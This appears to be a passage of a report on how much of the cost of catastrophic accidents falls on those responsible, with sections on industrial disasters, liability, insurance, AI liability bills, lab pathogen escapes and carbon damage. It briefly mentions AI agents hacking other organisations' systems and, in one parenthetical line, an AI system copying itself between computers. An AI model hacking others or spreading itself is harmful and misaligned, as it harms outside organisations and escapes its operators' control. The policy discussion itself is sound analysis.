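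None of the four companies went out of business because of its accident, and the Soviet Union's collapse had many other causes. BP, the clearest case of a company that a court found reckless and that suffered heavily for it, is still one of the world's largest oil producers. These accidents should be the most favourable case for the hopeful argument, because none of them directly damaged a rival's plant and the physical spillover loss was therefore close to zero.

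### The missing bankruptcies

Most of these five disasters became famous because they killed, displaced or endangered many outsiders, so the list overstates how much of the harm from accidents in general falls on outsiders. A chemical firm that blows up its own workshop, injures nobody else and closes a month later may get only a paragraph in a local newspaper. Such cases fit the hopeful argument, and there may be many of them.

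Large operators are also over-represented in these records. Usually only states and big companies can build reactors or drill in deep water, and they can absorb losses that would bankrupt a small firm. The survival of BP and TEPCO is therefore weak evidence about what happens to reckless operators in industries with many small firms.

Accident records also leave out the plants that took the same risks without having an accident, and careful operators who had bad luck. To work out how often recklessness ruins a company, researchers would have to list all the plants in an industry, judge how carefully each one operated before anything went wrong, and then follow their owners for decades.

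## Studies of share prices, liability and insurance

An accident costs a company money over many years, through repairs, lost sales, fines and a damaged reputation. The fall in its share price combines these costs in one figure, because investors lower their valuation of the company by roughly what they expect the accident to cost it. Economists have used this fall to estimate the actor's own loss (d), and falls in its competitors' share prices to estimate the spillover loss (b).

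### How an event study works

An event study compares a firm's share price after an accident with what the market predicts. A researcher first takes several months of earlier prices and estimates how the share usually moves:

expected return = α + β × market return

The return is the percentage change in a share's value in one day. β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is what the share usually gains or loses regardless of the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return expected from α, β and the market's movement that day.

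Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market falls by 1 percent on the day of an explosion, the share should fall by 1.2 percent. If the share falls by 3 percent instead, the abnormal return is −1.8 percent, which the researcher attributes to the explosion. This attribution is reliable only if no other important news about the company arrives at the same time.

Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010), in *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?*, studied share prices after 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. The 38 companies responsible lost an average of 0.76 percent of their market value on the day of the accident and 1.3 percent by the end of the next day, or about $306 million per accident. About three quarters of the accidents produced a loss, but only ten of the losses stood out clearly from the share's normal fluctuations.

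Companies lost more when they did more harm. Each additional death or serious injury was associated with a further loss of $164 million, and a toxic release with a further $1 billion. Investors also punished companies more heavily if they had had earlier accidents. So companies do bear some of the cost of the harm they do to outsiders.

The dollar figures are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for a toxic release runs from $190 million to $1.82 billion. An earlier study of American airline crashes, which Capelle-Blancard and Laguna cite, found a loss of only $38,000 per death or serious injury in 1985 dollars. The two deadliest explosions in the chemical sample happened at plants owned by Total and BP, so share price movements at these two giant companies may account for much of the $164 million.

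The longer-term effect is also uncertain. After six months the average loss was no longer distinguishable from zero, though toxic releases were still associated with an additional loss of about 12 percent.

A fall of 1.3 percent has little effect on selection. The worked example assumed an accident in one period out of ten, no harm to rivals, and a loss of 60 percent to the actor responsible. If that loss were 1.3 percent instead, it would cancel a speed advantage of only 0.13 percent a period. Cherkasova and Zakharova, in *Market Reaction to Environmental Disasters*, studied 32 companies involved in 80 accidents and likewise judged the market's reaction "not strong enough".

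Event studies, like the accident records, leave out many of the small firms most likely to fail, because private firms have no share price. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna started with about 200 explosions and dropped two thirds of them because no publicly traded company was involved.

### What happens to competitors' shares

The most famous disasters caused much larger falls in share prices. The table uses results that Capelle-Blancard and Laguna collected from Hill and Schneeweis (1983) on Three Mile Island, Blacconiere and Patten (1994) on Bhopal, and White (1996) on the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska.

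| Accident | Period | Company responsible | Others in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | March and April | −45.5% | Nuclear utilities −12.0%; other utilities −6.6% |
| Bhopal, 1984 | First six trading days | −31% | 47 chemical companies −1.3% |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | First 31 trading days | −12.4% | Competitors −1.7% |

(The falls for non-nuclear utilities and for Exxon's competitors are not statistically significant.)

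In all three cases, investors expected the responsible company to lose far more than the rest of its industry, as the hopeful argument requires. The owner of Three Mile Island lost 45.5 percent of its value and the other nuclear utilities lost 12 percent, so its value relative to theirs fell by 38 percent. After Bhopal, other chemical companies lost so little that Union Carbide's relative loss was almost the same as its total loss.

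Union Carbide's shareholders lost about $1 billion in the first month after Bhopal, roughly twice what the company later paid to settle with India. A year after the leak, the share price showed no abnormal loss. But by then another chemical company, GAF, was trying to buy Union Carbide, which pushed the price up, so the recovery doesn't prove that investors had stopped worrying about the disaster.

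The spillover after Three Mile Island is hard to interpret as harm to rivals in the strict sense, because American utilities at the time mostly served separate areas, though they shared a technology and a regulator. A second study, by Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), found that nuclear utilities lost between 5.7 and 7.2 percent over 30 trading days, while utilities without reactors lost 1.0 percent.

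Studies disagree about how Chernobyl affected utilities' share prices. One found that shares fell by 8.8 percent for American utilities with reactors and by 6.4 percent for those without. Another found a fall of 1.3 percent for nuclear utilities and 11.1 percent for those with a mixture of plants. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl, so the actor's own loss can't be estimated from a share price.

Corbet, McMullan and Sharma (2015), in *Do industrial incidents in the chemical sector create equity market contagion?*, found that accidents in the American chemical industry could either hurt or benefit competitors. Competitors lost substantially when an accident killed or injured ten or more people.

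### Hostages of each other

Accidents harm competitors mainly by alarming the public and regulators. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules for every American reactor, including well-run ones. Operators concluded that another meltdown anywhere could put all of them out of business. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the period, takes its title from this predicament.

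In December 1979 the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors visit each plant and rate it, and the chief executives hear one another's ratings at a private annual meeting. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that reactor operators had slept on duty. The institute then criticised the owner's management so severely that the company's two top executives left.

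A high spillover loss weakens selection, but it also gives firms a reason to police one another. Nuclear operators were unusually well placed to do this. They were few, they seldom competed for customers, and Rees stressed that the institute could rely on the NRC to step in if a company ignored its warnings.

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one American chemical firm lowered the share prices of others. The effect weakened after the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, in the late 1980s. But King and Lenox (2000) found that member firms were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The early programme, which had no outside inspections or real penalties, seems to have reassured investors without making its members more careful.

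Competitors sometimes cannot protect themselves. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany permanently closed eight reactors and set dates for closing the rest, and the last three shut down in April 2023. The owners had no connection to the Japanese plant, some 9,000 kilometres away, and the government chose which reactors to close first mainly by age. It later agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. Fukushima led the government to reverse its recent decision to extend the reactors' lives, though the accident was not the only cause of the closures, since an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002.

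### When the harm is larger than the firm

Courts can make an actor pay for harm to outsiders, but they can't collect more than it owns. Steven Shavell described the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm worth 10 that may cause harm of 100 counts at most a tenth of that harm when it decides how careful to be.

Suppose a firm has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that does 100 in harm, of which the firm would pay only 10. A safety system that costs 3 would halve that chance. The system prevents expected harm of 5, so it is worth buying. But it lowers the firm's expected payment by only 0.5, from 1 to 0.5, so the firm does better without it.

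The outcome depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In this example, only a firm worth at least 60 would buy the system. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care, so buying the system frees it from liability. A firm worth 30 would then buy it. The negligence rule has this advantage only if a court can later work out what proper care would have been, which is difficult with a new technology.

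Selection, by contrast, has its full effect on such a firm. If a firm worth 10 causes an accident with harm of 100, it loses everything, so its own loss d is 1, and outsiders bear the remaining 90. The firm disappears even though it had little reason to be careful, but its owners keep whatever they have already taken out and can start another company.

Shavell also showed that firms with few assets tend to buy too little liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover harm whose cost would otherwise fall on the victims. If a government requires these firms to insure, their premiums reflect more of the harm they might cause, and careless firms pay more if the insurer can observe how careful they are.

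### The Price-Anderson system

American nuclear law combines compulsory insurance with a limit on liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an operator must buy $500 million of private insurance for each large nuclear plant. If claims from an accident exceed that amount, all operators contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of up to about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together come to roughly $16 billion. An inflation adjustment in 2023 set the current contribution amounts, and Congress extended the act to 2065 in 2024.

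Liability ends at that total, and Congress would decide whether to compensate anyone further. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, and the system has never come close to its limit. The costs of an accident like Fukushima would exceed that limit several times over. The 2016 estimates for compensation, decontamination and waste storage there add up to about $90 billion at 150 yen to the dollar.

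Under the second layer, the operators insure one another. The operator that had the accident pays no more per reactor than a careful one, so this layer does little to select against reckless operators. But it gives every operator a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country, and that shared interest supports the work of the institute they founded.

### CrowdStrike and its customers

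Software companies usually limit their liability by contract. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in such outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that.

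CrowdStrike reported just under $100 million in costs from the outage over the next three quarters for which it gave figures, and it also offered customers discounts and free products. Those reported costs were less than 2 percent of the losses Parametrix estimated for large US companies alone. CrowdStrike kept about 97 percent of the subscription revenue that was up for renewal.

Investors at first expected the outage to hurt CrowdStrike much more than it did. Its shares fell by 11 percent on the day and by more than a third within about two weeks, but they had recovered by early 2025. Shares in SentinelOne, a direct competitor, rose by about 8 percent on the day of the outage. Investors therefore expected the competitor to gain, which favours the view that a catastrophe harms only the reckless actor, but the competitor's advantage didn't last.

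Delta Air Lines, which estimated its loss at about $500 million, sued CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike replied that its contract with Delta limited any payment to less than $10 million. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue several claims, including one for gross negligence, to which such limits may not apply.

### Proposals for AI developers

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make AI developers take into account disasters too large to compensate. He argues that courts should hold developers strictly liable for certain harms, and should add punitive damages when an accident that people survived could easily have been much worse. He also argues that governments should require developers to insure.

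Suppose a certain kind of AI failure usually causes harm of 1, but one time in a thousand causes harm of 10,000, which nobody could pay. The extreme cases add about 10 in expected harm for every ordinary failure. If a court awarded punitive damages of 10 after an ordinary failure, on top of compensation of 1, the developer would face roughly the whole expected harm, and the court could collect the money while there was still somebody to pay it.

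Weil's method needs a credible estimate of how close an ordinary failure came to a catastrophe, and experts might disagree by a factor of a thousand. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The method does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without smaller failures first.

In 2024, Cristian Trout drew on nuclear law to propose that developers of the most advanced AI have strict but limited liability for catastrophic accidents and be required to insure against it. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts discussed a version of the Price-Anderson system for AI at a Congressional Internet Caucus event on 13 October 2026. They pointed out that insurers would find the risk hard to price, because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. A shared weakness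 would be a serious problem for a mutual scheme, since several contributors could have accidents at once.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The most prominent bill is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced on 1 October 2026. It responds to attacks on other organisations' computers by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

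Under the bill, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and still failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop either company.

The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that hacking law generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Victims can still sue for negligence, and two lawsuits against OpenAI will test other existing laws.

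Hawley supports liability as a deterrent. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes his prediction that developers would "pay a little bit more attention" if they knew they would be liable. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face prison. Prison is one answer to the judgment-proof problem because it threatens executives with a loss that does not depend on their company's assets. But the October panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

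The bill had not become law by late 2026. Dickinson Wright wrote on 9 November that no federal statute yet covered liability for AI agents, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed the bill among proposals on 18 November. Congress would have to introduce a new bill in January 2027 if it did not pass this one first.

Another proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes it as a discussion draft. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their Senate majority at 56 to 44, short of the 60 votes most bills need, and President Trump can veto bills that pass.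 The roundup also reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for AI liability rules in November, so support is not confined to one party or to critics of business.

### Contracts and insurance exclusions

Congress is considering making developers pay, but developers can shift the cost to their customers by contract. Dickinson Wright reported in November that one of the largest AI providers had updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause reduces the developer's loss but doesn't make an accident less likely. It binds only those who sign it, so a company that hasn't signed can still sue the developer if someone else's agent breaks into its systems.

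A customer that accepts responsibility may not be insured for it. Verisk, which writes standard insurance forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering more for AI agents. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* lists AIG and Chubb among the insurers that can use the existing exclusions.

By the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not show how many policies contain it, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, adds that no state-licensed insurance product was available to replace the lost cover. Lucas (2026)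 reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by 13 November the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies.

Insurers worry most about what they call silent risk. Many ordinary business policies neither include nor exclude losses caused by AI, so an insurer may have taken on a risk it never charged for. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is silent. Insurers also have few past losses to base premiums on, and a flaw in one popular model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once.

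Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objects that exclusions will cause more uncertainty and disputes, and plans to advise clients to leave insurers that impose them. Brokers act for the companies that buy insurance, so Marsh has an interest in keeping cover broad. It concedes, however, that AI agents create some new risks.

Existing insurance cover for AI errors is small compared with the potential liabilities. The German reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, while specialist insurers put the largest AI companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. A $50 million policy would pay at most half of one percent of a $10 billion claim. The biggest developers could pay many claims themselves, and without insurance they bear more of the harm they cause. When a small company with few assets lacks enough cover, its victims go unpaid.

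A company that an AI agent attacks may have to rely on its own insurance. *When AI Goes Rogue*, published by the British law firm Stewarts on 3 December 2026, explains that ordinary cyber policies cover unauthorised access, whether by a person or a program, and that few cyber insurers have adopted AI exclusions. The business that built or ran the agent is less certain to be covered. Its cyber policy may not pay for attacks on others, and its professional liability policy generally requires someone to allege that the business itself did something wrong.

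## Estimates for hazards that reach everyone: pathogens and climate

Courts and insurers can estimate the cost of an explosion because its damage is limited in extent. A contagious disease can keep spreading long after the accident that released it, and carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever people emit it. An escaped pathogen usually harms one laboratory worker and very occasionally millions of people, while every ton of carbon dioxide affects almost everyone slightly.

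### What laboratory accidents usually do

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) compiles published reports of 309 people who caught an infection at work or in training, eight of whom died. Half had caught *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning. One outbreak among students and laboratory employees in 38 American states accounted for 109 of the *Salmonella* cases, and some children who lived with infected people also fell ill.

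The review separately lists 16 escapes, in which a pathogen got out of the building or equipment meant to contain it. Six caused no known infections, and five caused infections in people. The largest of those five, a 2019 leak from an animal vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, gave 10,528 people brucellosis, a bacterial disease that causes fever. The other four infected 21 to 23 people between them.

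American figures also suggest that most accidents harm nobody outside the laboratory. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites 639 release reports that US laboratories sent to the Centers for Disease Control between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of these reports involved an infected worker, and none of those workers died or infected anyone else.

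These counts are incomplete. According to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, few countries require laboratories to report accidents. Blacksell and colleagues warn that their total may be "the tip of the iceberg" and that published reports probably favour the more serious cases. A later review, Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues' *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. Three more years are unlikely to explain so large an increase, so the totals probably depend heavily on which reports each search finds.

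Leaks look much more harmful in lists of famous cases. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, count 70 reported leaks since 1901, of which 80 percent caused cases in the community and 41 percent caused deaths. But leaks that harm nobody rarely get into the historical record.

### Large but local outbreaks

The Lanzhou leak spread more like the gas cloud at Bhopal than like an epidemic. The bacteria drifted downwind from the factory, and people breathed them in. Brucellosis rarely passes between people, so the outbreak was limited to those the contaminated air had reached. The authorities revoked the factory's licence and reported no deaths.

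Anthrax doesn't normally spread between people. In 1979, a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air, and Soviet reports later gave 96 cases and 66 deaths. Most of the victims lived or worked within 4 kilometres. The true toll is unknown because the secret police reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The government blamed contaminated meat, and according to Dhawan and colleagues, President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only 13 years later. As long as the government denied it, victims had little hope of getting compensation from the facility.

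### Why most escaped infections die out

A pathogen can spread around the world only if each case causes more than one new case on average (a reproduction number R above 1). Even then, a chain of infections may end early by chance. Epidemiologists calculate the probability of this with a branching process, a model in which each case causes a random number of new cases, independently of the others.

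Let q be the probability that a chain of infections starting from one case eventually dies out. If that case infects n people, each starts a new chain, and all n chains must die out, which has probability qⁿ. Averaging qⁿ over the possible values of n gives an equation for q.

If everyone is about equally infectious, n follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent chance events. The equation is then

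q = e^(−R(1 − q))

For R = 2, the solution is q = 0.20. One escaped infection therefore starts a lasting outbreak about 80 percent of the time.

People are not equally infectious, however. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, allowed for this by using a negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter, k. The smaller k is, the more the infections are concentrated among a few people. The equation becomes

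q = [1 + R(1 − q)/k]^(−k)

With R = 2 and k = 0.1, q is 0.89, so a single infection has about an 11 percent chance of starting a lasting outbreak. Cases still infect two people on average, but 74 percent infect nobody, compared with 14 percent under the Poisson distribution.

A k of 0.1 is realistic for some diseases. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* gave an estimate of about that value early in the pandemic, so roughly 10 percent of infected people may have caused 80 percent of the spread.

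| R | Chance of a lasting outbreak if cases spread evenly | Chance if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 11% |
| 3 | 94% | 16% |

When some people infect many more others than most do, a single escape is less likely to start a lasting outbreak, but the outbreaks that do take hold tend to grow faster because they usually begin with someone who infects many people. The risk also grows with repeated escapes. If each infection has an 11 percent chance of starting a lasting outbreak, six separate infections have a 50 percent chance of starting at least one.

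Merler and colleagues cite an estimate that a laboratory has a 0.3 percent chance of releasing a dangerous pathogen in any one year. Suppose 40 laboratories work for ten years with a virus for which R is 2, and each release infects one person. If nobody tries to stop the spread, the chance of at least one lasting outbreak is 62 percent when cases spread evenly and 12 percent when k is 0.1. (Similar arithmetic would apply to an AI system that could copy itself from computer to computer.)

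### Six people with SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease, killed nearly 800 people before the World Health Organization declared it under control in July 2003. Over the following year, the virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. Blacksell and colleagues attribute one case each to the Singapore and Taiwan escapes and 11 to the Beijing escape.

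Six people caught the virus in these laboratories, four of them in Beijing. Five of the six infected nobody else, including a Taiwanese researcher who flew to a conference in Singapore after catching it. The sixth, a graduate student in Beijing, infected her mother and a nurse. Her mother, a physician who had looked after her, died, and the nurse infected five more people.

Early reports gave a smaller total for the Beijing outbreak. Fleck, in *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain*, counted nine cases. According to Dhawan and colleagues, two students at the same institute had caught SARS in February, but their cases became known only later.

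So many people infected nobody that uneven spread fits the data much better than even spread. If R is 2 and everyone is equally infectious, the chance that at least five of six people infect nobody is about one in 4,000. If R is still 2 but k is 0.1, meaning a few people cause most infections, the chance is about one in two. Quarantine may partly explain why so many people infected nobody, since health officials isolated some patients before they could infect many others.

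SARS was also unusually easy to stop. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* explained at the time that people were not infectious until they had symptoms, so officials could find patients and isolate them in time. Officials isolated or quarantined nearly 700 people in Beijing. The institute closed on 23 April 2004, although a few staff stayed to look after animals and continue essential experiments.

### A simulated influenza escape

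Influenza is harder to stop, because up to half of infections may come from people without symptoms. Merler and colleagues simulated the escape of a new strain from a laboratory in Rotterdam. They modeled individual people in Dutch households, schools and workplaces, starting each run with one infected worker.

Without a response, the virus caused an outbreak about 25 percent of the time if R was 1.1 and more than 80 percent if R was above 2. Merler and colleagues then added a response in which officials closed the laboratory, traced and quarantined contacts, and shut 90 percent of schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. They counted an outbreak as contained if it ended within five months with fewer than 1,000 cases. The response contained outbreaks more than 90 percent of the time, but only if R was no higher than about 1.5. Estimates of R for the 2009 influenza pandemic range from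 1.2 to 1.6, and the 1918 virus probably had an R of at least 1.8.

Most outbreaks either stayed small or became epidemics. The typical contained outbreak involved three infections. When nobody noticed the escape and R was 1.5, the virus infected about half the population.

Such escapes can go unnoticed because the worker and colleagues may have no obvious symptoms while the virus spreads among strangers. For more contagious strains, escapes went unnoticed in about 5 percent of simulation runs when officials could detect 60 percent of infected close contacts, and in up to 15 percent when they could detect only 40 percent.

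For the less contagious strains in the model, an escape in rural Wales was three to five times less likely to cause an outbreak than one in London. So an organisation can lower the risk to the rest of the world by choosing a remote site, but it gets very little of the benefit itself. The model leaves out vaccines and antiviral drugs, which might improve the odds of containment.

### The influenza of 1977

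The 1977 influenza is the clearest case of a worldwide epidemic that probably began with human error. An H1N1 virus appeared in northeast China in May 1977 and soon afterwards in the Soviet Union, about twenty years after H1N1 had disappeared from people. The new virus closely matched strains from 1949 and 1950. Influenza normally changes a great deal over nearly three decades, so someone had probably kept this virus frozen.

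Researchers still disagree about how the virus got out. *A self-fulfilling prophecy pandemic* (2024) argues that an outbreak in 1976 raised fears of an H1N1 pandemic, that laboratories thawed old strains as a precaution, and that one of these strains escaped and caused a pandemic. A newer study by Wertheim and colleagues, reported in The New York Times (2026), found that the virus had mutations typical of viruses grown in laboratories. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall took this as evidence of a failed trial of a vaccine made from weakened virus. If she is right, the virus spread from volunteers or patients rather than escaping from a laboratory.

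The illness was mostly mild and mainly affected people under 21, who were too young to have immunity from the earlier strains. It did cause deaths, mostly among older people, but estimates of the number vary widely. Descendants of the virus kept circulating until 2009.

The outbreak harmed people everywhere, yet no institution has admitted responsibility or paid compensation. The outbreak therefore left the careless institution no worse off than careful ones.

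The origin of COVID-19 is much less certain, so it can't count as evidence for either side. According to Dhawan and colleagues, a WHO advisory group considers spread from animals the best-supported explanation but says it can't exclude a laboratory accident, because it did not receive all the information it requested.

### Blame and competitors

Even when investigators can trace an outbreak to one place, they may not be able to identify who caused it. Foot-and-mouth disease, which infects cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out in 2007 near Pirbright in England. A public research institute and the vaccine company Merial shared a site there, and both kept the virus. The authorities culled 1,578 animals, and losses were estimated at £200 million. The institute and the company blamed each other, and the exact source remains uncertain.

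In 1955, the American company Cutter Laboratories accidentally sold polio vaccine that contained live virus. Dhawan and colleagues report 164 cases of severe paralysis and ten deaths, including people who caught polio from vaccinated children. Vaccination rates then fell in many countries, so rival companies that made safe vaccine also lost customers. A jury later made Cutter pay damages even though it did not find the company negligent, and Cutter remained in business.

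### Why the source of carbon dioxide does not matter

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, and much of it stays there for centuries. A ton emitted in Ohio therefore contributes as much to a heatwave in Bangladesh as a ton emitted in Dhaka. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (2021), the United Nations' climate science body, estimated that every trillion tons emitted warms the planet by about 0.45°C.

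Burning coal also produces soot and other pollutants, which mostly harm people downwind. A city that closes a coal plant gets much of the benefit of cleaner air, but it shares the benefit of lower carbon emissions with the rest of the world.

### How much of the damage a country bears

The social cost of carbon is the total future damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, expressed in today's money. In *Country-level social cost of carbon*, Ricke, Drouet and colleagues (2018) divided this total among countries. They used climate models to project how much each country would warm, past data to estimate how temperature affects its economic growth, and projections of its population and income.

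Their median estimate for the whole world was $417 a ton, with a two-in-three chance that the true figure lay between $177 and $805.

| Country | Its own damage from one ton | Approximate share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| India | $86 | 21% |
| United States | $48 | 11% |
| Saudi Arabia | $47 | 11% |
| China | $24 | 6% |

China emits nearly a third of the world's carbon dioxide, but by these estimates other countries bear about 94 percent of the damage. Ricke and colleagues found that Canada, Russia and northern Europe would gain from some warming because their climates are cold.

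Emitters often lose a smaller fraction of their resources than their rivals do, whereas the hopeful argument depends on emitters losing a larger fraction. A ton emitted in China costs India more than three times as much as it costs China, and India's economy is about a fifth the size of China's, so India loses more than fifteen times as large a share of its national income. If Russia does gain from warming, its emissions improve its position in both absolute and relative terms.

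The division among countries is much less certain than these figures suggest. The estimate for the United States alone ranges from $1 to $118 a ton. The method also leaves out losses that cross borders, such as disrupted trade, so a cold country could lose even if its own farms did better.

Ricke and colleagues based these figures on evidence that a warmer climate permanently slows growth in hot countries. Nath, Ramey and Klenow later concluded in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?* (2024) that the effect lasts for years but not forever, partly because new technology spreads between countries and keeps their growth rates from diverging. Their projected damages are a quarter to a half of those from models with permanent effects. The difference is greatest for very hot and very cold countries, so both India's loss and Russia's gain would probably shrink.

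Governments must decide whether to count the damage their emissions do abroad. In 2017, the first Trump administration began counting only damage within the United States. The US Government Accountability Office (2020) found that the resulting estimates were about one-seventh of the earlier ones, which included damage worldwide. In 2021, the Biden administration returned to a global figure, at first about $51 a ton, and in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency raised it to $190. In 2025, the second Trump administration told agencies to stop using any such estimate unless the law required it.

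### Damage from individual companies

A company bears an even smaller share of climate damage than a large country does. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) estimates the losses that 111 producers of oil, gas, coal and cement caused through extreme heat.

Researchers ran a climate model twice for each company, once with all historical emissions and once without those from the company and its products. The difference gave the company's contribution to global warming. They then estimated how much hotter this warming had made the five hottest days of the year in each region, and how much income each region had lost as a result.

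For 1991 to 2020, the losses from all 111 companies' emissions came to $28 trillion. Chevron's emissions caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of that. The central estimate for BP was roughly $1.45 trillion, more than 20 times what the company expected to pay for Deepwater Horizon. These figures cover only extreme heat, not rising seas or storms. The worst losses were in the tropics, far from most of the companies' headquarters and shareholders.

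Such estimates might let a court assign part of the damage to a company. But most of the emissions came from customers who burned the fuel, and the court would have to decide how much responsibility they bear. The estimates also leave out what people gained from the energy. If a court ordered a company to pay in full, the judgment-proof problem would arise again, because the central estimate for Chevron, almost $2 trillion, is several times the company's market value.

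Efforts to collect much smaller sums have made limited progress. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, asked the German energy company RWE to pay about half a percent of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake, in line with the company's share of historical emissions. In May 2025, a German court rejected his claim because the danger to his house was too small, but it accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable. New York passed a law in 2024 to collect $75 billion from fossil fuel companies over 25 years, about a quarter of one percent of Callahan and Mankin's total. The federal government sued to block it.

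### When a country's own share is enough

Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig (2024) argued in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* that the total damage from a country's emissions is so large that even a fifth of it exceeds the cost of many cuts. This challenges the view that a country bearing only a tenth or a fifth of the damage has little reason to cut its emissions unless others do the same.

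Most earlier studies examined how a country's economy fared when that country was unusually warm, but Bilal and Känzig examined how the world economy fared when the whole planet was, for instance because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. They found that storms, droughts and other extremes were much more closely associated with global temperature than with a single country's temperature. In the first version of their paper, a temporary 1°C rise in global temperature lowered world output, with the loss peaking at 12 percent several years later.

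This implied a social cost of carbon of $1,056 a ton, of which the United States would bear $211. Bilal and Känzig compared that with a cost of about $80 per ton avoided through the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that subsidised clean energy. On these figures, every ton avoided would leave Americans $131 better off, even if no other country acted. With a more conventional global cost of $151 a ton, the American share would be about $30, and the same policy would cost the country more than it saved.

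The policy breaks even at a global cost of $400 a ton for a country that bears a fifth of the damage, and at $8,000 a ton for one that bears 1 percent. The argument therefore works only for large economies, such as the United States, China or the European Union as a whole. It does not depend much on the exact American share. At the 11 percent that Ricke and colleagues estimated, damage to the United States would be about $116 a ton, still above the break-even point of $80.

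This argument is about deterrence, so the government compares its own costs with its own savings, and it should act even though other countries receive four fifths of the benefit. Selection would still favour the countries that did nothing. If the United States pays $80 to avoid emitting a ton, its rivals also avoid their share of the damage but pay nothing. The United States ends up richer than if it had done nothing, but slightly poorer relative to them.

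Deterrence also requires a government to believe the estimate and care about losses that are mostly decades away. In 2025, Congress cut back many of the subsidies that Bilal and Känzig used as their example.

### How reliable is the larger estimate?

Bilal and Känzig's main data cover about 60 years, which include only a handful of strong El Niños and large volcanic eruptions. Anything else that affected the world economy in the same years could distort the result. They control for influences such as oil prices, but a worldwide temperature change leaves no unaffected countries for comparison. The older method compares countries that had a hot year with countries that did not, but this leaves out any damage that all countries suffer together, which is what Bilal and Känzig want to measure.

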